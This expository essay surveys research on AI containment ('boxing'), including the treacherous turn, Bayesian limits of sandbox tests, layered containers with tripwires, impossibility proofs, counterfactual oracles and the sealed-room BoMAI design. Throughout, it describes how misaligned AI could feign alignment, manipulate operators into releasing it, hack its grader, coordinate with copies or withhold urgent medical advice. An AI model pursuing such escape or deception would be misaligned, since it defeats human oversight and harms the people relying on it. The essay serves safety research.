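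These reasons are strong for a superintelligence that people want to use in the outside world. They are weaker for a system of roughly human ability, which may not be able to escape its box, and for a system that never needs to leave. A laboratory might give factoring problems to the same confined machine for decades. Bostrom's ranking also allows both classes to be used at once, and he thought developers should consider doing so while still working on a system's motives.

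### Domesticity

Domesticity is the clearest example of a motive that makes a box effective. Bostrom considers an oracle that aims to answer questions accurately while otherwise affecting the world as little as possible. It would have no reason to look for a way out of its box, because escaping would be a large effect of the kind it wants to avoid. The box then has to withstand accidents and mistakes in how the goal was defined, but not a determined attack.

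In principle this requires much less than teaching a machine everything people value, but the designers still have to say which effects count. A correct answer about a cancer treatment may have the enormous effect of saving millions of lives. The designers would want to allow that effect but forbid the effects of an answer that manipulates its reader. To do that, they need some account of what it means to inform people without manipulating them, so defining even a modest goal involves part of the problem of specifying human values.

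Whether domesticity counts against the strong claim depends partly on what "aligned" means, and the two sides may disagree only about that definition. By Byrnes's definition, a domestic oracle is aligned if its designers intended it to have narrow ambitions. A defender of the strong claim could therefore say that the box works only because the system is already aligned. But if alignment means sharing the values of humanity as a whole, a domestic oracle is far from aligned and may still be safe to use in a box.

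### The treacherous turn

Containment is supposed to give developers time to check a system's motives, and Bostrom's best-known objection is that this check may fail. He calls the danger the treacherous turn. While a misaligned AI is still weak, it has a reason to cooperate and to look more trustworthy as it gets smarter, because its developers would change it or switch it off if it behaved badly. Once it is too strong to stop, it no longer has that reason and begins to pursue the goals it had all along.

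Bostrom imagines a period in which people find this danger harder to believe in. Driverless cars crash less as their software improves, and people conclude from this and many similar cases that smarter machines are safer. Developers then test a very capable AI in a sandbox and let it out after it behaves perfectly there.

Bayes' rule shows how little the sandbox test may have taught them. The rule says that evidence should change a belief only to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false:

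P(aligned | pass) = P(pass | aligned) × P(aligned) / P(pass)

Suppose that developers have built 100 aligned systems and 100 misaligned ones, and they don't know which are which. Of the aligned systems, 99 pass the test and one fails through an honest mistake. The misaligned systems know how to behave in a test, so 98 of them pass too. Of the 197 systems that passed, 99 are aligned, so passing the test raises the probability that a system is aligned from 50 percent to 50.3 percent.

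Now suppose a better test catches 40 of the 100 misaligned systems. Then 99 aligned and 60 misaligned systems pass, and the probability that a system that passes is aligned rises to 62 percent. That is a useful improvement, but a failure is still much more informative than a pass. Of the 41 systems that fail, 40 are misaligned, so a system that fails is almost 98 percent likely to be misaligned.

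Repeating the test helps only if its results are independent. If every misaligned system has a 40 percent chance of failing each time, then a system that passes five tests in a row is about 92 percent likely to be aligned. But if 40 of the misaligned systems always fail and the other 60 never do, the first test removes the 40, and developers learn nothing more from repeating it. The probability then stays near 61 percent. A single test can't distinguish these two cases, so developers also need to know why the misaligned systems fail. In late 2026, researchers were measuring how often models recognize that they are being tested.

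A box can make a test of alignment less informative. A system that sees no way out won't try to escape, so a misaligned system in a leakproof box passes as easily as an aligned one. To learn more, developers would have to offer a fake escape route that convinces a system expecting such tricks.

A treacherous turn can also happen without any pretense. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to please the project's sponsor. While it is weak, it does this best by being helpful, so its developers see exactly the behavior they want. When it becomes capable enough, it finds that it can produce more pleasure by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. The AI would have passed every test until that option was within its reach, and because it never hid anything, concealing the tests from it would not have helped. The developers would have had to notice the flaw in the goal itself, or test the AI when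 it could already use the electrodes.

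## 2016 to 2021: containment as engineering, risk models and a proof of impossibility

Chalmers and Bostrom worried mainly about superintelligence, which they did not expect any useful box to hold for long. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues took up an easier case, in which a laboratory is testing a system about as capable as a very smart person, doesn't know the system's goals, and needs results it can trust. They treated this as a problem in computer security, where engineers routinely run programs they don't trust.

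Their example is an AGI whose only objective is a high score in a Super Mario video game. Human players have found bugs that let them skip levels and even run their own code. The AGI would treat these bugs as part of its world, like running and jumping. It might use one to write the largest number that fits in the game's score field, 2,147,483,647. If the software that passes scores to the AGI can hold larger numbers, an even higher score is possible, and the AGI has a reason to break out of the simulated game console into the computer that runs it. There it might discover the internet and many other Mario games with low scores. Like Yudkowsky's traffic controller, it can come into conflict with its box without valuing freedom, because each step outward raises its score.

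### What a container has to protect

Keeping the AGI off the internet is only part of the job. Babcock and colleagues set six requirements for a container:

- It blocks unintended channels, such as deleted files that the system can still read from a disk's free space.
- It protects logs and debugging tools, so that a programmer sees the computation that actually took place and not what the system wants her to see.
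- It supports tripwires that the system can neither remove nor study in detail.
- It makes every run repeatable, so that researchers can replay odd behavior with extra instruments attached.
- It lets researchers restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It stops tests that run at the same time from exchanging information.

Several of these protect the test rather than the outside world, so an air gap (a physical disconnection from outside networks) is not enough. Repeatability is especially useful with a system that usually behaves well. If it misbehaves once, researchers can give it the same inputs again and look for the cause.

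No existing software met all six requirements. Sandboxes and virtual machines, which simulate one computer inside another, came closest. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major product of this kind they looked at had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years. They thought engineers could probably fix the flaws people can find, but saw no reason to expect the products to withstand something smarter than people.

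They therefore proposed building a container from several layers of different kinds, so that one bug would not open all of them, and putting alarms in the outer layers. A system that broke through the innermost layer would still have to defeat the next one, and the alarms might already have alerted its developers. The layers provide much less protection if the system can bypass them all at once through its output, for instance by getting a person to run code it has written.

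### Why an imperfect box can be worth having

Babcock and colleagues classify earlier proposals such as Yampolskiy's as heavy containment, which severely limits what developers can do with a system. Light containment, such as a firewall or an ordinary sandbox, takes about as much effort as adding a software library. Medium containment, such as stopping the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, has noticeable drawbacks.

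They expected developers in a competitive field to refuse heavy containment, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect box was often no box. A light box would probably not hold a superintelligence, but it might hold something weaker. It could also protect a group that has built an AGI without realizing it, since the box only has to hold until they notice. If a failed escape attempt sets off an alarm, developers can shut the system down and reset it so that it cannot build on its progress.

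These benefits depend on how developers behave. Babcock and colleagues warned that people might switch off a tripwire that kept raising false alarms, or break something essential to security because it got in the way of their work.

In 2017 they agreed with critics such as Vinge that containment is not a long-term solution. They wanted to use it to develop and test value learning and corrigibility, the two properties they thought would make a container unnecessary. A corrigible system helps its creators fix its bugs, or at least does not resist them. This is an early statement of the reverse claim, and Byrnes later made a similar case for using sandboxes early in training. It also makes containment easier, because the box has to hold only until alignment research succeeds.

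But alignment research can weaken the containment it needs. A system cannot learn what people value without information about their preferences, and the same information would help it manipulate them. Hiding human psychology from a system to protect its guards also makes value learning harder to study. Babcock and colleagues hoped that some information might be enough for value learning but not for manipulation, though they had not identified any. They expected value learning to weaken this kind of secrecy, so other precautions would have to make up for the loss.

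### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, a superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold. Three give it the power to do so: superintelligence is possible through self-improvement, people build a system that can start the process, and containment fails. The other three concern what it does with that power: people fail to make its goals safe, the AI does not make them safe by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on them.

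Containment has two stages in this model. Takeoff limits stop a system from improving itself into a superintelligence. If they fail, superintelligence containment may stop the system from becoming powerful enough to dominate the world. The second stage fails if developers never set it up or the system escapes.

In Barrett and Baum's tree, confinement, by which they mean restrictions built into the machine, is one of two measures that make escape less likely, not a separate barrier. The other is AI enforcement, in which other AIs hold the dangerous one back. Enforcement works only if those AIs are both able and motivated to do so, so this form of containment depends on their goals even if it assumes nothing about the dangerous AI's goals.

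Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about how the two stages combine. They write that containment fails if takeoff limits "or" superintelligence containment fails, but in the next sentence they require both to fail. Only the second version fits their definition of containment. If each stage independently has a 10% chance of failing, containment has a 1% chance of failing when both stages must fail, but a 19% chance when either failure is enough, which is worse than using one stage alone.

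Barrett and Baum describe two approaches to making a system's goals safe. Some researchers wanted to prove mathematically that the goals were safe before anyone switched the system on. Others wanted to train the system toward safe goals while it improved itself, somewhat as parents raise a child. Either approach can fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the code has a bug or an adversary interferes. Barrett and Baum could not tell whether measures before launch or during self-improvement would be enough on their own or whether both were necessary, so they marked that point in the tree "AND/OR?".

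One event can cause failures in both the containment and goals branches of the tree, even though they look separate. In a hard takeoff, a system improves too quickly for people to intervene, so they can't limit its growth as it happens or train its goals along the way. Anyone who assigns probabilities to the tree has to allow for this shared cause.

### How the two barriers combine

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Assume that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe if it escapes and that an aligned system never causes one. By the formula given earlier, the risk is then P(misaligned) × P(escape | misaligned).

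| | 20% of systems are misaligned | 10% of systems are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 20% | 10% |
| Box that 5% of misaligned systems escape | 1% | 0.5% |
| Same box, but more capable systems, of which 90% escape if misaligned | 18% | 9% |

The box cuts the risk from 20 percent to 1 percent with the weaker systems, but only from 20 percent to 18 percent with the more capable ones. Halving the share of misaligned systems halves the risk in every row.

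The formula alone doesn't establish this case for putting alignment first, because halving the escape rate would also halve the risk. Alignment looks better here because the example assumes that greater capability raises the escape rate but doesn't change the share of misaligned systems. That share could rise too, if small errors in a system's goals matter more as it becomes able to consider more plans.

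The table also depends on the assumption that better alignment work removes misaligned systems that can escape and those that can't in equal proportion. Suppose a developer builds 1,000 systems, of which 200 are misaligned and ten of those can escape. Better training corrects 100 of the 200. But the ten can escape because they are good at deceiving people, and the same skill lets them deceive their trainers, so none of them is among the 100 corrected. The share of systems that are misaligned has fallen from 20 percent to 10, but the share of those that can escape has risen from 5 percent to 10, so the overall risk is still 1 percent.

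For the same reason, multiplying the two barriers' overall failure rates understates the risk. Among the original 1,000 systems, 20 percent are misaligned and 1 percent escape. Multiplying these rates gives 0.2 percent, or two catastrophes, when there are ten. The multiplication would be correct only if aligned and misaligned systems were equally likely to escape. A developer who tests a box mostly on well-behaved models makes a similar error, since few of those models try to escape, which keeps the measured escape rate low.

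Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether their failures are independent. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the risk is still one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including training on human feedback and having AIs debate each other, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses.

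Dung and Mai did not study containment, but at least two of the weaknesses they list would also affect boxes. A sudden jump in capability could defeat both a training method and a sandbox that worked on earlier models, and a company unwilling to pay for safety may skimp on both. They recommend that researchers often favor a safeguard that fails for different reasons from the rest, even if it is less reliable. By that standard, a simple physical barrier may add more to a set of alignment techniques than another alignment technique would, because cutting a cable works the same way whatever the system learned in training.

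### The proof that containment is impossible

A mathematical argument from these years appears to show that containment must fail, which would make such calculations pointless. In the preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called strict containment infeasible in theory and in practice. In the final version (2021), they called it impossible.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The prediction would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist.

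Alfonseca and colleagues use this result as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input and always gives a correct answer to whether running that program would harm people. A controller could use it to block every harmful program and allow all the others.
2. Take any program T with any input. T only computes and has no contact with the outside world, so it cannot hurt anyone.
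3. Write a second program, HaltHarm, that runs T and then, if T stops, does something that harms people. HaltHarm does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

For example, T might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Harm would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether this version of HaltHarm is dangerous.

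Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program on any input and has at least one way to harm people. A perfect controller for it would then need Harm, so no such controller can exist.

The proof does not depend on the system's intelligence. HaltHarm is only a few lines long, and a very stupid system that could run any program would raise the same difficulty. The proof therefore doesn't support the strong claim, which requires that boxes get worse as systems become more capable.

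Alfonseca and colleagues give a more practical illustration of how hard programs are to predict. One abstract machine with five internal states stops only after 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, researchers believed that about 40 other machines, which behaved irregularly, would never stop, but could not prove it. If programs this small can be so hard to analyze, inspecting a large AI system's code is unlikely to reveal everything it will do.

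### What the proof leaves open

The proof concerns a particular kind of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. Such a strategy has to judge every action without error. An ordinary box restricts access without judging actions. Someone can cut a network cable, for example, without knowing what the program on the other side would have done. The proof itself relies on such a box in its second step, where T is harmless because it has no contact with the world.

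The proof also concerns every possible program, while developers need to know about the one they are building. This is the main point of *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

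Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. CSER answers that even these problems are not arbitrary, and that a system good at solving them would mostly run programs likely to finish and to help. CSER is right that the proof does not rule out a safe superintelligence. But showing in advance that a particular complex system is safe is much harder, and CSER concedes that such systems may be unpredictable in practice. An agent that writes and runs its own code also comes fairly close to fitting the assumption CSER rejects.

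The proof rules out only a controller that never blocks a harmless program and never allows a harmful one, so a controller can also avoid the impossibility by blocking too much. Suppose it allows a program to act only if it can prove within an hour that the program is harmless. If its rules of proof are sound and its definition of harm is right, it never allows a harmful program to act. It will block many harmless ones, perhaps including the version of HaltHarm that tests Goldbach's conjecture, which is inconvenient but not catastrophic.

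Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. If the errors include letting harmful programs through, a low error rate across many programs offers little protection against a system that searches for the exceptions. It is safer to design the controller so that it errs only by refusing harmless programs.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a cautious box of this kind. A second program, the judge, checks each answer before it leaves the box and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable stock reply. The judge only has to assess one existing answer at a time, not predict everything the model might do. The method works for any model that always finishes its computation, which developers could ensure with a time limit.

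Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. The judge has to recognize a harmful answer, including a blueprint whose dangers no person has understood. Defining it requires much of the same knowledge about what people want as alignment does. Developers can make the judge's task easier by allowing only simple answers, but this makes the AI less useful, as such limits usually do.

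In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) treats such losses as unavoidable. If an AI must attach a proof of safety to every action, for example, it cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker. Restricting an AI to being an oracle rules out everything it could have done directly.

### The same limit applies to alignment

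If the impossibility of a perfect check were a reason to give up on boxing, it would also be a reason to give up on checking alignment. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that when some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. Such properties include "never harms people" and "always does what its designers intended".

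Melo and colleagues apply the argument to alignment itself. If a program could verify whether any AI is aligned, an AI could run that verifier on its own code and misbehave only if the verifier approved it. The verifier would then be wrong about at least this AI. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI systems from parts already proved aligned, instead of trying to check a finished system of unknown design. This resembles CSER's advice to write programs that people can verify. But such a proof is only as good as its definition of alignment, and writing that definition is again the problem of writing the judge.

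Gumbau Mezquita extends the limit to systems that rewrite themselves. Even if developers have verified a system today, no general procedure can determine whether its next version will still be safe. They can restrict the changes it may make, or stop it after each change and check again. Both are forms of containment, so a system verified as aligned may need containment to stay aligned. He also accepts that no theorem can settle whether a particular system will become unsafe.

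These results limit what people can prove about a system, but don't show that it is unsafe. An AI may be aligned, or a box may hold, even if nobody can prove it. The results therefore give no reason to prefer alignment to boxing.

Although Yampolskiy had helped write the containment guidelines, he argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI, either by limiting what it can do or by shaping its goals. He thinks people can hope for safer AI but not perfectly safe AI, and that partial safety is not enough when the danger is extinction.

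That standard is too strict to guide a choice between safeguards, because none of them meets it. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. A superintelligence would be far more dangerous than a phone application, so its developers would need much stronger evidence of safety. But they would still have to compare risks that are all above zero, and the impossibility proofs do not distinguish a risk of one in ten from one in a billion.

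## 2017 to 2020: boxes that work because of the goal given to the system

The impossibility proofs concern every possible program, so they do not rule out a box designed for one particular kind of system. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers described two such designs, both meant for systems far more capable than people. In each, the designers choose a reward that the system cannot increase by getting out. Both designs are examples of the weak claim, and the researchers specified exactly which property of the goal each box relies on.

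### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and its box is perfect, so it can affect the world only through its answers. But at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would therefore give that answer.

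If operators shut an oracle down before anyone reads its answer, it has no reason to manipulate its readers, but it also has no reason to tell them the truth. The counterfactual oracle is meant to give it a reason to answer truthfully without giving it a reason to manipulate. After the oracle answers, a random draw hides the answer from everyone with a small probability ε. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. A program later scores the hidden answer by comparing it with what actually happened. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

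Let U(a) be the score the oracle expects for answer a if nobody reads it, and let c be the fixed reward it gets if somebody does. Its expected reward is then:

ε × U(a) + (1 − ε) × c

The second term is the same for every answer. (In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version c is zero, but any constant would work.) Only U(a) varies, so the oracle does best by choosing the answer that would score highest if nobody read it. This choice is the same for any ε above zero.

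For example, suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail this year. An honest answer would score 0.8 whether or not anyone read it. A confident prediction of collapse would score 1.0 if people read it, because depositors would panic and make it true, but 0.3 if nobody did. In the last column below, the draw hides 1 percent of answers.

| Answer | Score if read | Score if unread | Expected reward, ordinary oracle | Expected reward, counterfactual oracle |
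|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Manipulative | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.003 |

The ordinary oracle, whose answers people always read, starts the panic. The counterfactual oracle gives the honest answer, and people read it 99 percent of the time. The protection comes from giving the same reward for every answer that anyone reads. If operators also scored those answers, the manipulative answer would have the higher expected reward whenever people read more than about 71 percent of answers, so hiding some answers would not be enough by itself.

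The scoring method must also make an honest answer the system's best choice when nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke use proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting what she expects. One such rule deducts the square of the error. If a share price is equally likely to end the year at 10 or at 20, a forecast of 15 loses 25 points either way, while a forecast of 10 loses either nothing or 100 points, for an average of 50.

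### What the unread answer leaves out

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Public predictions were partly self-fulfilling. After one, a company earned 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network learned only from erased predictions, which nobody saw. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on public predictions did not, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if nobody saw the prediction. A forecaster scored on the accuracy of its public predictions would have predicted 10.5 for the same company, which would then have earned 10.5.

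The experiment shows the design's drawbacks but doesn't show that the design is safe, because a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons could not have planned to manipulate anyone.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) presents this drawback as an objection. The counterfactual oracle's answer assumes that nobody reads it. Once someone does, that assumption is false, and the answer describes the wrong world if the outcome depends on what readers believe. The alternative is to ask what will happen once people have read the answer, but such a question can have several correct answers. Either prediction, that the bank will survive or that it will fail, might make itself true, so an oracle that picks one decides what happens to the bank. The counterfactual oracle avoids making that decision but is less accurate as a result, except on questions such as next week's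 weather, where the outcome doesn't depend on who reads the forecast.

The design also limits what people can ask, because a program must be able to grade the answer automatically. To ask whether a medical treatment works, operators must be prepared to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. They also don't get to see the erased answer, and they must not ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects them to do so, its prediction will take the second oracle's influence into account.

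In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes show that careful operators can still run into this problem. Suppose two companies each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices for a world where nobody reads its own answer but people read the other's. The two can then arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction, just as a single ordinary oracle might. Whether one company's design works therefore depends partly on what other companies are running.

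### Short answers and short-lived goals

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, resembles Yampolskiy's protocol. People read every answer, but the oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators believe to be safe. Yampolskiy's protocol could not stop an AI from spreading a plan over many harmless-looking replies. Armstrong and O'Rourke address this by limiting the oracle's goal to the reward for its next answer, so that it gains nothing from such a plan.

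The same danger returns if several oracles work on one question. Suppose operators think any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. But if they can only check the two halves together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message gets them released.

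### A sealed room with the operator inside

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies the idea of a short-lived goal to an agent that can work on any task an operator can grade. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a reinforcement learner, a system that learns which actions bring it the most reward. "Myopic" means that it pursues only rewards in the near future. The usual worry is that a very capable reinforcement learner would take control of whatever supplies its reward, and then of anyone who might interfere.

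BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these steps. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for every remaining step. The next episode starts when an operator has come in and the door has locked again.

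BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase its reward for the current episode. It cannot affect anything outside until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it will get for that episode, so power in the outside world is worth nothing to it. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the operator has been giving 0.7 per step, and after step 40 BoMAI sees a way to persuade him to go out and connect it to the internet. If it does so, it ends the episode with 28 points instead of about 70. BoMAI would therefore lose reward by talking its way out, which is how the AI player won in Yudkowsky's games.

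BoMAI's incentive to keep the operator in the room can even be too strong. In the online discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), a post presenting the design, the commenter Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If he does, BoMAI will say no, because a yes would make him leave the room.

In the proposed room, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones. Near-vacuums separate the layers, and a Faraday cage around the outside blocks radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams, so he never touches the computer. If sensors detect a rise in pressure in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and explosives destroy the whole apparatus. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether the operator could signal to the outside by blocking neutrinos, and note that a person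 blocks only about one every few years. They think a nation or a large company could afford to build all this.

BoMAI's box has to be strong because the system has no incentive to leave only if nothing it does can affect the outside world in a way that changes its reward before the episode ends. If it could get a signal to someone who could raise the reward in time, it would have an incentive to send one.

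The design therefore needs both the goal and the room. An agent that wants reward only for the next hour might still seize control of its reward within that hour if it weren't confined to the room. If its goal extended beyond one episode, an agent in the room might use the operator to gain power now and benefit later. If the design works, it is a serious problem for the strong claim, whether or not BoMAI counts as aligned. If it doesn't count, a box can hold a misaligned system far more capable than its operator. If it does, boxing still adds safety, because the same system would be dangerous outside the box.

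### What the theorem establishes

Power outside the box is worthless to BoMAI, but BoMAI must also believe this, and it has to learn how its rewards are produced. It does so by comparing hypotheses, one being that its reward is the number the operator types and another that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that accepted the second might trick the operator into starting a process after he leaves that eventually changes the stored number. Cohen wrote in the discussion that it had taken him months to notice this possibility.

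The solution is to give the second kind of hypothesis a lower starting weight. To predict the rewards in an episode, such a hypothesis has to track events outside the room as well as inside it, which should take more memory. BoMAI therefore gives each hypothesis a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the hypothesis uses during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells cut the starting weight by a factor of 1,024.

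An earlier draft penalized slow hypotheses. Paul Christiano pointed out that a hypothesis could avoid that penalty by containing a ready-made table of predictions for a huge number of early episodes, so the penalty would start to matter only long after BoMAI had become extremely capable. Cohen paid him a $90 prize for the comment, and the version that Cohen and colleagues published in 2020 penalizes memory use instead.

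They call a hypothesis benign if, roughly, it implies that an episode's rewards do not depend on any outside event that BoMAI's actions in that episode bring about. Their safety theorem is:

As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign hypotheses, and never goes back to any other kind, approaches 1.

The proof assumes that:

- The true description of the world is among the hypotheses BoMAI considers.
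- Any hypothesis that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

With enough experience, BoMAI's preferred hypothesis becomes accurate. By the second assumption, an accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one, so a harsh enough penalty almost certainly rules out such hypotheses eventually, leaving only benign ones. A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes so that it can learn from them.

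The second assumption is the most open to doubt. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at successful programs for ten standard test tasks, such as balancing a pole or walking on two legs, and found that larger tasks tended to need larger networks. They don't claim this settles the matter, because a direct test would have to compare the memory needed to model a room with the memory needed to model the room and its surroundings, and they had found no data on that.

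The word "asymptotically" in the title is a large qualification, because the theorem doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes safe or how an operator could tell that it has. Until then, BoMAI may hold a hypothesis that gaining power outside the box would increase its reward, and acting on it once could be enough for a catastrophe. Christiano thought this kind of safety was easier to prove than Cohen suggested, because the proof assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong before the system becomes safe.

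Cohen and colleagues answer informally that BoMAI never sees the outside world directly, so it should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans involving the outside world. They think it could easily learn this in the episodes where the mentor chooses its actions. That seems plausible for a system that starts out knowing nothing, but much less so for one that starts as a language model, which has already been trained on a great deal of text about the outside world.

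### What the system has to want

BoMAI pursues its reward by definition, because its algorithm calculates which actions bring the most reward. But nobody can run that algorithm, because it has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds. A practical version would probably be a trained neural network, and so would a counterfactual oracle. Developers choose the reward they train a network on, but they don't directly choose the goal it learns. Dai makes this point in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) and calls it misleading to say that Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles are safe. Training may not produce a system whose goal is limited to the current episode and to the case where nobody reads the answer.

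Because the random draw comes after the answer, the oracle can't tell which answers will count for training, so it can't behave well only on those. But this deters only an oracle that cares about its score. An oracle that wants to get a harmful message out may need people to read only one answer, and each answer has a 99 percent chance of being read.

Both designs also require a system that ignores later episodes. In the bank example, the honest answer was worth 0.008 to the counterfactual oracle. If an answer today could persuade the operators to hide 10 percent of later answers instead of 1 percent, each later honest answer would be worth 0.08. An oracle that counted future rewards would give a worse answer today to bring that about. Rubi and Johannes describe other versions of the problem. An oracle that maximizes total accuracy would steer people toward asking many easy questions, while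 one that minimizes total errors would discourage them from asking any.

It is unclear whether training produces the required short-sightedness. Ofer, commenting on Dai's post, described a training method that leaves a network alone when it succeeds and scrambles it when it fails. Each update depends only on the current episode, but the networks that survive are those whose behavior also leads to success in later episodes. Ordinary training adjusts a network toward whatever would have improved the current result, which should discourage it from sacrificing that result for later ones. But another commenter argued that a network trained to plan ahead within an episode might naturally keep planning past its end. Rubi and Johannes think that short-sightedness may well be the default for oracles, but that nobody can yet guarantee it or test for it.

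A short-sighted oracle could still cooperate with copies of itself. If it expects the copies to reason as it does, it may treat its own choice as evidence about theirs and give an answer that helps them, expecting their answers to help it. Rubi and Johannes therefore want an oracle that ignores the consequences of its answer, whether direct or through copies. They think such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default.

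The system must also have no incentive to attack the process that computes its reward. A counterfactual oracle's goal is a high score from the grading program, and Alex Turner objected that making this program hard to hack "runs into the same problems as boxing", since the operators are still running a system that looks for ways around them. The fixed reward given when people read the answer is vulnerable too. With ε at 1 percent, an honest answer has an expected reward of only 0.008. If a manipulative answer had a 2 percent chance of getting a reader to change the recorded reward from 0 to 1, that chance would add almost 0.02. Dai replied that a program that only measures the distance between two stored numbers should be much harder to subvert than a human reader. That is probably right, but it means the oracle needs a secure box around its grader as well as the right goal.

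These requirements all concern the system's goals, so they belong to alignment. They are much less demanding than an understanding of human values. In one respect they are also less demanding than Bostrom's domesticity, which needs a definition of which effects on the world count, whereas a clock and a door are enough to define an episode. One suggestion in the discussion of BoMAI was to call such a system "aligned", in the sense that goals limited to events in a room don't interfere with anyone else's. But training a network to have no goals that extend beyond the episode is still an unsolved alignment problem, even though people can state the goal precisely.

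### Long tasks and harmful answers

Short-sightedness rules out much of what people want from a capable system. BoMAI's operator has to decide on the reward before he leaves the room, so he can't wait to see whether a proposed cancer treatment works and can reward only a proposal that convinces him. Cohen suggested that a researcher could take the proposal away, test it, and come back better able to judge the next one. This might work for problems where failed tests are cheap and instructive. Dai doubted that it would work for a question such as how to build a safe AGI without a box, because each criticism of an answer would also be optimized to sound convincing, and checking it would take another episode. A counterfactual oracle can predict events in the distant future if the grader stays secure until the outcome is known, but it can't carry out a project.

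Later researchers tried to recover some of this lost ability. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which an agent considers only the reward for its next action, but that reward includes an overseer's opinion of whether the action will be useful later. The overseer does the long-range planning, so the agent can plan only as far ahead as the overseer can judge, and it has no incentive to set up a trick that would raise its reward several steps later. For example, a coding agent would gain nothing by writing weak tests that its later code could easily pass. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says this significantly reduces such tricks, but warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval and that short-sighted training makes agents perform worse.

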